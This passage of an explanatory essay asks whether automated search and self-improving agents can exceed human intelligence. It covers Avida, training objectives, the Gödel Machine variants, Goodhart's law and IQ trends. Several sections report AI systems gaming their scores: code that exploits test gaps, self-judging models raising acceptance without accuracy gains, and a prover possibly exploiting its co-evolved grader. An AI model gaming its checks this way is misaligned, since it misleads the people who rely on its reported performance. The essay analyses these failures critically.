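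All these estimates based on brains leave out the environment the animals lived in. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) quotes the objection that nobody can know how the neurons should fire without also computing the environment they respond to. Engineers would have to simulate the realistic world that evolution already had. Simulating it down to the last molecule would take an infeasible amount of computation, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers would need anything close to that accuracy, since AI programs already learn in very abstract settings such as games and symbolic mathematics. I think they are right about abstract reasoning, but the objection is stronger for abilities that depend on physical detail, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

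### Was it luck?

The estimates also assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. It is therefore not obvious that we can infer from our existence how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and most of their paper deals with it.

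Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence favours possibilities with more people. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, which cancels the evidence from your room number and makes the two outcomes equally likely.

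The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, which is a good reason to distrust it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our own existence is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so we need other evidence.

Other animals provide some evidence that intelligence did not evolve only by luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools, and crows and elephants also evolved considerable intelligence separately from us. We would exist even if octopuses were stupid, so the selection effect cannot explain their abilities. But all these animals inherited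 neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have evolved by luck.

The timing of human evolution provides more evidence. Suppose intelligence requires *n* steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all *n* steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *f* is about 0.8. The chance of finishing this early is therefore about 80% with one such step, 21% with seven and 1% with twenty.

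This makes it very unlikely that there were hundreds of improbable steps, but it puts no limit on how improbable any single step was. The same model implies that at most one such step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but don't defeat it.

Luck matters less to the sceptics' argument than it might seem, because even a one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> success shows that intelligence can arise without an intelligent designer or judge. But if evolution was that lucky, engineers could have no hope of repeating the process, because they might have to simulate a vast number of planets.

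### Rewarding the steps

Evolution happens wherever things copy themselves, the copies vary, and some copies do better than others. Computer programs can meet all three conditions, so evolution does not require living things. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a platform called Avida to study how small self-copying programs evolve a complicated ability.

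Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could copy themselves but do nothing else useful. Copying sometimes introduced random errors. A new program replaced either its parent or a neighbour, so programs that copied themselves faster gradually displaced slower ones.

Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, called EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs' only logic instruction was "nand", which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nand operations, along with other instructions that move the data around. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. An answer with even one wrong bit earned no extra speed.

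Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned extra speed.

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 (0%) |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs than those with all nine rewards, about 21 million on average against 12 million. That did not help, because there are about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of 50 instructions. EQU might still evolve this way occasionally, since a true success rate of 6% would produce no successes in 50 populations about one time in 20, but the difference from the 46% success rate with all nine rewards is far too large to be chance.

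This matters for premise 4, which treats the fitness function as a problem of recognising the final goal. The reward for EQU alone identified success perfectly but was useless, because every program that could not yet perform EQU got the same score. The simpler rewards worked because they gave different scores to programs that were all far from the goal. A search for superhuman intelligence would also need a score that separates slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones, starting with those the designers already have.

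The rewards for simpler functions also did not have to follow one exact path. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each of the eight simpler functions, and for every pair of them, and EQU still evolved in at least one of ten populations in every case. The first programs to perform EQU did so in many different ways, usually by reusing instructions that had evolved for simpler functions.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, 111 changes led from the original program to the first one that could perform EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness when they appeared, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. The last change before EQU appeared cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, the program could no longer perform EQU. A designer who kept only the single best variant each round, as in the chess example, would have discarded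 the program with that change.

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that can build on simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, where nature supplies the simpler useful functions, but engineers have to supply them themselves. These researchers already knew how to perform EQU and had written a 19-instruction program for it. Avida is therefore an example of a useful fitness function, but not evidence that people can write one for abilities they lack.

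### Why artificial evolution runs out of steam

Other programs have made promising discoveries and then stopped improving. The best-known early cases are AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM combined simple mathematical concepts into new ones and explored those that its rules of thumb rated as interesting. Eurisko could also change the rules of thumb. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considers them the closest that early AI came to a program that learns without a fixed limit, but both eventually stopped making progress. He adds that genetic programming, the method used in the maze example, has the same problem.

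Hall's explanation is that each structure a search builds gives it more parts to combine, which makes the space of possibilities larger. In Avida, for example, the most common program at the end of the population described above had 83 instructions. There are about 10<sup>117</sup> programs of that length, compared with fewer than 10<sup>71</sup> of the original length. A search that tries the same number of candidates each day therefore covers a smaller and smaller share of the possibilities.

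Hall argues that, by this reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it did not, he concludes that some technique must keep narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that engineers might discover it and use it in software. But the observation selection effect applies here too, because if evolution usually stalls at single cells, only planets where it went further have anyone to notice. Hall also does not describe the technique. Reusing old functions may be part of the answer, since it made some large programs easy to reach in Avida, but it did not make Avida's programs improve without limit.

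Avida's programs also faced a limit unrelated to the size of the search. Avida rewarded only nine functions, so once a program performed all nine, it could get no reward for a new one. It could still improve by copying itself more efficiently.

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, study how to avoid such limits, a topic they call open-ended evolution. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes this as evolution that keeps producing new and increasingly complex results. Life on Earth is the clearest example. The term still has no agreed definition, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). Most artificial systems improve quickly at first and then stagnate, according to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), because the population settles on a solution that no small change can improve.

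One proposed remedy is to make the candidates part of each other's environment. Faster predators favour faster prey, which favour still faster predators, so the test gets harder without anyone rewriting it. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a software version, a food chain in which programs earn energy when others use their output. Self-play in Go is similar, since a player's opponent improves along with it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists such interactions among the suggested requirements for open-ended evolution, along with a large space of possibilities and structures built from smaller structures. However, competition doesn't always produce intelligence. Parasites and immune systems have competed throughout the history of animals without either becoming more intelligent.

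Measuring open-endedness brings back the problem of the missing test. *TerraLingua* notes that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody expected. One response is to score novelty itself. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), an AI model looks at a simulation of moving patterns and proposes a new target for it to evolve towards. A separate score measures how different the simulation looks from all its earlier states. The method raised that score slightly, but a pattern can keep looking new indefinitely without being able to solve any problem.

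### Selecting for problem-solving directly

Engineers might make up for much of this by selecting for problem-solving itself, which evolution never did. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways to search more efficiently than evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Engineers can also leave out immune systems, stop generating changes known to be fatal, and arrange tests in order of difficulty. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and that luck often decided which animals reproduced, whereas an artificial test can measure the desired behaviour much more cleanly.

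Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's total for evolution is a little over 14 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training run. If engineers can save 15, a search as effective as evolution would take less computation than that training run, but if they can save only 5, it would take over a billion times more.

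The sceptics' best response is that engineers cannot select for "problem-solving" until they choose particular problems to score. Success on those problems is a proxy for the intelligence they want, and a program can score well through a trick without having that intelligence. Natural selection does not have this difficulty, because leaving more descendants is not a proxy for anything else, even when an animal does it through a trick.

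The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a choice between slow tests that are right and fast tests that may be wrong. If a company's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of information about millions of decisions, and it would take a huge number of companies to learn which decisions were good. Death gives animals just as little information, but animals have also evolved faster signals such as pain. Pain is a sometimes misleading proxy for damage, but an animal can learn from it many times in one life. Animals whose signals mislead them too badly leave fewer descendants, so natural selection, the slow test, keeps the fast signals roughly accurate.

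Engineers can copy this arrangement by using quick tests to guide the search and slower real-world results to check whether the quick tests still work. For the slow test to produce steady improvement, though, whatever passes it must be copied reliably. The same essay points out that companies vary and go bankrupt but cannot reliably copy themselves, which may be why the average company seems little more efficient than one of 50 years ago, apart from gains from new technology. The economy, Mahoney's other example of a test that works above the level of one person, may be a good test of companies without producing steadily better ones. Software does not have this weakness, because a successful program can be copied exactly, and developers already run evolutionary searches over AI agents.

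Choosing a proxy is also easier than defining intelligence. Reproduction is a very poor measure of intelligence, since bacteria reproduce far more than humans do, yet selection for it produced human minds in one lineage. This worked because our ancestors faced problems where better thinking led to more descendants. Similarly, an engineer's tests must reward greater intelligence more than they reward shortcuts. The engineer must also keep finding harder problems that meet this condition as the candidates improve.

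## What do AI developers optimise, if they cannot score intelligence directly?

Developers of language models score how well a model predicts text, whether its answers pass an automatic check, and how highly a second model rates them. Developers use these scores as proxies for intelligence because raising them has made models better at many tasks that nobody scored.

### Predicting the next word

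A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) Training compares those probabilities with the word that did come next. For a text of *N* words, the training loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the word at position *t* and *p* is the probability that the model gave it after reading the words before it. Developers usually take natural logarithms, but base 2 gives an answer in bits.

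Suppose a text begins "The capital of" and continues "France is Paris". The model gives "France" a probability of 1/16, "is" 1/2 and "Paris" 1/2. The losses on these words are 4, 1 and 1 bits, an average of 2 bits per word. If training raises the probability of "Paris" to almost 1, the average loss falls to about 1.7 bits.

The training procedure calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is much more efficient than trying random variants. The loss also distinguishes between models that are all far from the goal, whereas the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU failed because their reward did not. Raising the probability of the right word from 1% to 2%, for example, lowers the loss on that word by one bit. Nobody has to judge the model's predictions, because the training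 text already contains the right words.

Reducing the loss can produce general skills because the next word in a text can depend on many different things. A model must predict 7,608 after "317 × 24 =" and the murderer's name on the last page of a detective story. It can memorise a multiplication that appears often in its data, but it needs a method of multiplying to predict the answers to those that don't appear there. Since people write about almost everything they do, this single score rewards a wide range of abilities.

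The loss is still a poor measure of any one ability. Suppose one word in 1,000 depends on difficult reasoning, and a model raises the probability it gives that word from 1/16 to nearly 1. The average loss falls by only 0.004 bits per word, and slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower it by the same amount.

### Can a model outdo the people who wrote its data?

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. A language model imitates many people at once, so it may outperform each of them, although this training goal seems to support the sceptics, since a perfect imitator of people would make people's mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can "transcend" its sources, meaning that its average score on a test is higher than that of the best individual source.

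The simplest way a model can outperform its sources is for their errors to cancel out. Suppose 20 of 100 writers know a country's capital and the other 80 name 40 different wrong cities, two writers for each. The model learns to give the right city a probability of 20% and each wrong one 2%. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will be right, although four in five of its sources were wrong. Abreu and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on claims about fictional people and places from 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to that of one expert when it chose answers at random according to their probabilities. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can outperform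 even a single source if that source knows the right answers but sometimes makes random slips.

People also write more about what they know. If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, each would score 50% on a test covering both fields equally. If each also writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that reproduces the text, errors included, would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

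Finally, a model can combine facts from different sources. If one writer knows who someone's employer is and another knows which city that employer is in, the model may be able to name the city where the person works, though neither writer could.

These results show that a model trained by imitation can outperform every individual it learns from, which is all that Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires. It may still fall short of what the same people could work out together. Errors cancel only if people make different ones, and when most writers share a misconception, the model's most likely answer is that misconception. The experiments also tested whether models knew facts and could combine them in simple ways, which is much easier than discovering something new.

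Training a model to predict text can also reward ability above that of the text's writers, because people often record results they measured rather than worked out. A chemist who reports the melting point of a new compound, for example, has read it off an instrument. To predict that number, a model would need to know more chemistry than the chemist did. The training objective would reward that ability, but training may not produce it.

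### Answers that a program can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on problems with a verifiable reward, a score from an automatic check. The model attempts each problem many times. A program gives each attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, programming, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects.

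This is no longer imitation, because the check ignores how the model reached its answer. A method that no person has written down earns the same reward as a familiar one. As with AlphaGo Zero, the score still works when the model is better than its designers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* identifies the main weakness as answers that pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits gaps in its tests. The maze program that stored the right turns had the same problem on a smaller scale.

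### Learned evaluators

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is well written. For tasks like writing one, developers ask people to choose the better of two responses from a model, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for quality.

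Most comparisons of how far training gains spread to other tasks change both the problems and the scoring method, so it is hard to say which matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, using either mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests, with answers scored by either an automatic check or a reward model.

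| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Each of the first two columns shows the share of problems solved on one benchmark, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response, adjusted for length. Training on checkable mathematics problems greatly improved programming, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but by less than half as much as chat training did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, did not close this gap and reached only 30.3% on the conversation measure.

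The model trained on chat did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, even though its evaluator was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Another possibility is that the model had already learned most of these skills from predicting text, and that almost any sensible training brings them out. In support of this, 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains on checkable tasks. On hard competition problems, however, the trained models were more likely to find a correct answer even when every model had 32 attempts, so training did more than make them consistent.

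The conversation scores are also limited because the judge was another language model. They show that the responses became more appealing to an AI judge, but finding out whether the responses became wiser requires a different test.

### A program that edits itself

AI systems that rewrite their own code are a more direct test of the missing-fitness-function claim, because there must be a way to decide which changes to keep. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict rule. His hypothetical machine may change any part of itself, including the part that searches for changes, but only after proving mathematically that the change will help it reach its goals.

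*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the first system described here, calls this requirement impractical. Even when a change is simple and seems helpful, such as giving a programming system a new tool for running tests, nobody can prove in advance that it will help, because that depends on how the underlying language model responds to the tool.

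*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model connected to a program that lets it run commands and edit files. Only the program changes, while the language model stays the same. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original, and repeats the following steps.

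1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. Every agent has some chance of being picked.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if that score is lower than its parent's.

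After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might make the same kinds of changes. For example, the agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts and have a language model choose the best.

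*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the results of switching off parts of the system. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of each agent changing itself, the SWE-bench score reached only 39%. Without the archive, each new agent had to build on the latest one, and the score reached 23%. As in Avida, some steps toward the best agent lowered the score at first.

The improvements also helped on a different benchmark and with a different language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When both used a newer language model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems and the original solved 19%.

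A programming benchmark was a good enough fitness function for agents to improve their own code, without anyone having to define intelligence. This does not refute premise 4, since people wrote the benchmark and its problems were well within human ability. The frozen language model also limited how much the agents could improve. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Fable 5 has since scored 95% on the same benchmark, so better language models have raised the score much further than rewriting the code around an old one did.

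### Judging an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that scores higher on programming problems will also be better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a programming task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some agents with modest scores had very successful descendants, while the descendants of some high-scoring agents made little progress.

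The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade's score is the total number of problems its members have solved divided by the total they have attempted. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 problems and its two children solve 28 and 26. Agent B solves only 25, but its two children solve 32 and 36. A's clade has solved 84 of 150, or 56%, and B's has solved 93 of 150, or 62%. Since A and B have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would rank A higher as a parent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher.

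The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests every new agent on a whole batch of problems, however badly it starts. At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more problem. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least as large as the number of agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. It chooses parents partly at random, favouring those with better clades, and the choice becomes less random as the budget runs out.

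The clade measure, calculated without the descendants it was supposed to predict, correlated at 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The practical benefit was mostly speed. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the new system raised the score from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in the same experiment. The new system solved only two more problems, but it used less than half the computing time.

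In a longer search on all 500 problems, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than that of any human-designed agent using the same language model. The search had used those same problems to choose its changes, so a fairer test is the 207 problems in a related benchmark that it had not used. The final agent solved 83 of these, the original agent 72, and a leading human-designed agent with the same language model 82. The search therefore improved the agent and matched human engineers, but did not clearly surpass them.

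Choosing parents by their descendants also avoids part of Mahoney's objection. He doubted that a parent could tell which of its children were more intelligent. Here no agent has to make that judgement, because the system scores each child by how well its own descendants perform, although still on problems that people chose.

### Goodhart's law

A search that keeps whatever scores highest will favour both good candidates and candidates with inflated scores. As a result, a measure that tracks quality well among ordinary candidates becomes less reliable once someone selects for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

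How much an imperfect test harms selection depends on the kind of errors it makes. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates gets a score equal to its quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally. The top score will typically be about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the average, but half of that lead is error. The winner's true quality is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, while a perfect test would have found a candidate at about 3.2. Selection still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests.

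The results are much worse when a search finds a way to increase the error in a score without limit. A student can gain only so many marks by improving at a subject, but can get full marks by obtaining the answers. The same is true of a model trained against a learned evaluator. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites research showing that as training keeps raising the score from a reward model, the quality the score was supposed to measure can start to fall.

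Self-improving systems have already raised their scores without getting better at their tasks. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model judged its own outputs and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden set of answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was meant to learn. In both cases, a test that was not used to choose the changes exposed the problem.

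Many researchers do not use such a test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not influenced the search, and only 22% checked the results of at least two complete runs. There is even less evidence that the process of improvement itself gets better. To show this, researchers should give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four made this comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver is weaker evidence, because the improvers in the two runs were soon working on different code.

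*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked AI systems to develop new agents on their own and checked each run for cheating. None of the new agents fully surpassed the human-built agents used for comparison on SWE-bench or on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

### When the evaluator improves too

If agents learn to exploit an evaluator, or satisfy it completely, developers can replace it with a better one. But a search with a changing standard may drift until agents produce bad work and evaluators approve it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tried to prevent this by testing the evaluators too. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep adapting because the species around them do.

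Each member of the archive is now a set of programs. In the version for scientific papers, each set contains a writer, a reviewer and a third agent that edits the code of all three, including its own.

- Between checkpoints, one reviewer is frozen and scores every writer. The search otherwise works like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so the standard for writers does not move.
- Meanwhile, the search produces new reviewers and tests them on the ground truth, a fixed set of real papers with known decisions to accept or reject them.
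- At a checkpoint, the best new reviewer takes over only if it beats the current one on the ground truth. In a tie, the current one stays.
- After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. The writers themselves survive, and the new reviewer scores them again when the search returns to them.

The system is deliberately cautious when it compares reviewers. It gives each one a score that the reviewer's true accuracy has a 95% probability of exceeding, under the system's statistical model. This score is lower than the share of decisions the reviewer got right. A reviewer that gets 9 out of 10 right scores about 64%, while one that gets 80 out of 100 right scores about 73%. The second ranks higher because getting 9 out of 10 right could easily be luck.

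The old scores had to be erased. In a trial that kept them, the ranking of the writers hardly changed when a better reviewer took over, so the new reviewer had little influence on the search. But rescoring old work after every test would make the total amount of rescoring grow with the square of the number of tests. The checkpoints therefore come after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on, which keeps the total number of scores to redo to at most twice the number of tests.

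Iacob and colleagues already had automatic tests for programming, and they added a reviewer to judge the code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of the problems not seen during the search. A version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine without a changing evaluator solved 75.0%. Both used GPT-6 Astra with little time to reason. With the same limit and a standard program around it, the model solved 68.8%. On Polyglot, the new system scored 71.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 69.9%, and the new system used fewer tokens in its search.

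These differences are small. The two agents solved 23 and 21 of only 28 unseen DeepSWE problems, and 119 and 116 of 166 on Polyglot. The researchers also ran each search only once, so it is unclear how much was luck. A test with a walking robot gives slightly better evidence, because they repeated it five times. In this test, they gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's path instead of changing the evaluator. Agents from all five searches could then train the robot to jump, a task they had not practised, compared with agents from three out of five searches when the walking task stayed the same.

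### Papers and proofs

Writing papers is a better test of the idea, because no program can check whether a paper is good. The baseline system kept the same reviewer throughout its search. Each system's best writer then produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers decided which to accept.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted from the baseline writer | Papers accepted from the Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
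| Fixed reviewer written by people | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The improvement does not depend on the system's own reviewer, since the average still rises from 26% to 44% without it. But one reviewer accepted 5% of the papers and another accepted 86% of the same ones, so they cannot all be measuring quality well. No human expert read the papers. The result shows that the writer got better at satisfying several different AI reviewers, which is harder than satisfying one but may not be the same as doing good science.

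For mathematical proofs, the ground truth was a set of proofs that people had graded from 0 to 7. The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Three AI graders marked each system's proofs for 20 problems. The comparison included a hand-built prover.

| Prover | Average mark, all three graders | Full marks, all three graders | Average mark, without the Red Queen grader | Full marks, without the Red Queen grader |
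|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 4.07 | 55.0% | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 45.0% | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen | 4.33 | 48.3% | 4.03 | 42.5% |

With all three graders, the Red Queen prover had the highest average mark, but the hand-built prover earned full marks more often. Full marks matter more because a proof with a gap does not prove anything. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the Red Queen prover also lost its lead in average marks.

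That grader gave full marks to 60% of the Red Queen prover's proofs, while the other two gave them to 40% and 45%. One would expect this gap if the prover had learned to exploit its own grader. But that grader also agreed with human grades more often than the others did, so it may have correctly given full marks to good proofs that they marked down. Only human graders could settle the question. With only 20 problems, each proof also changes a grader's figure by five percentage points.

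### Is a fixed test a ceiling?

In a blog post about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that the test used to score a self-improving agent limits how good the agent can become. They compare such an agent to a student who studies for one exam and stops improving once the exam is easy. In their experiments, when they kept the same reviewer throughout the search, the writer eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted, although only half of the human papers in the ground truth had been accepted. From then on, the reviewer's decisions could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

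This is true of a fixed list of problems and of a judge with fixed blind spots, but a fixed rule can keep distinguishing better systems from worse ones. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players under the fixed rule that the winner is better, and a factoring test can always use larger numbers. In domains like these, developers can make the problems harder without a better judge.

Papers have no such rule, and Iacob and colleagues concede that the Red Queen system has a limit there. The ground truth keeps the reviewers from drifting, but it also ties them to what it can measure. If the system compares reviewers by their exact scores on 100 papers, each replacement has to get at least one more paper right, so there can be at most 100 replacements. A reviewer with a perfect score agrees with every recorded human decision, including the mistaken ones.

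An imperfect ground truth can still identify a judge who is better than the people who supplied it, so the human level is not quite the limit. Suppose the recorded decisions are wrong 10% of the time, at random. A perfect reviewer will agree with 90% of them, while a reviewer that is right 90% of the time, as the people were, but whose mistakes are independent of theirs will agree with only 82%. The same effect lets a language model outdo its sources, and it has the same weakness here. If the people all undervalued a certain kind of paper, a reviewer without that prejudice will score lower than one that shares it, as happens to good judges in TASTE.

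Iacob and colleagues hope to add other goals to the ground truth. Their first attempt addresses a bias in the baseline reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Each time the system replaced its reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. Its agreement with the ground truth was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline reviewer.

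The new goal added a standard that was not in the recorded decisions, but people had to supply it. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if AI-written papers are about as good as human ones. If the AI writer became much better than people, rewarding reviewers for rejecting its papers would push the search in the wrong direction. To notice this, the researchers would need a ground truth that does not come from reviewers' opinions, such as a record of which findings other laboratories have repeated. Such records can take years to collect.

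## If human brains are not improving, how do designers become more capable?

Premise 2 includes the claim that humans are not getting smarter. Measured by intelligence tests, this was false for most of the twentieth century, when each generation scored higher than the one before. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise is easy to miss because test publishers periodically reset the average score to 100. Researchers detect it by giving one version of a test to people born in different decades, or by giving the same people an old and a new version. People score higher on the old version because their scores are set against a lower standard.

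*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples of almost four million people in total, from 31 countries, between 1909 and 2013. IQ scores rose by 2.8 points a decade, nearly 30 points in all, but some abilities improved faster than others.

| Kind of test | Example of a task | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Continue a series of numbers | 4.1 points |
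| Spatial | Recognise a cube after it has been rotated | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale (a mixture) | | 2.8 points |
| Crystallised (learned knowledge) | Name the capital of a country | 2.1 points |

The gains later slowed. Fluid scores rose by only 2.2 points a decade after 1985, and crystallised scores by 0.4 after 1987.

In some countries scores have since fallen. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to decline sharply. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and were falling by the early 2000s, and Finnish scores began to fall after 1997. A Danish study, *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries worldwide.

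Nobody has settled why IQ scores rose or why they later fell in Norway. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* suggests that better nutrition and medical care may have raised scores until further improvements made little difference. One explanation for the Norwegian decline is that people now use digital devices for calculation and that the vocabulary tests contain outdated words. If so, scores fell partly because people gave up a skill when they had a better tool for it, and someone with a lower arithmetic score and a calculator can still solve more problems than their parents could.

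### What has been rising?

A rise of 30 points over a century cannot mean the same as a gap of 30 points between two people today. In 1909 about 1 person in 740 had an IQ of 145 or more. If the bell curve had moved up by 30 points without changing its shape, about 1 person in 6 would have reached that level by 2013, but nobody has observed such exceptional ability in a sixth of the population. Psychologists therefore disagree about whether general intelligence (*g*) has risen or only certain skills.

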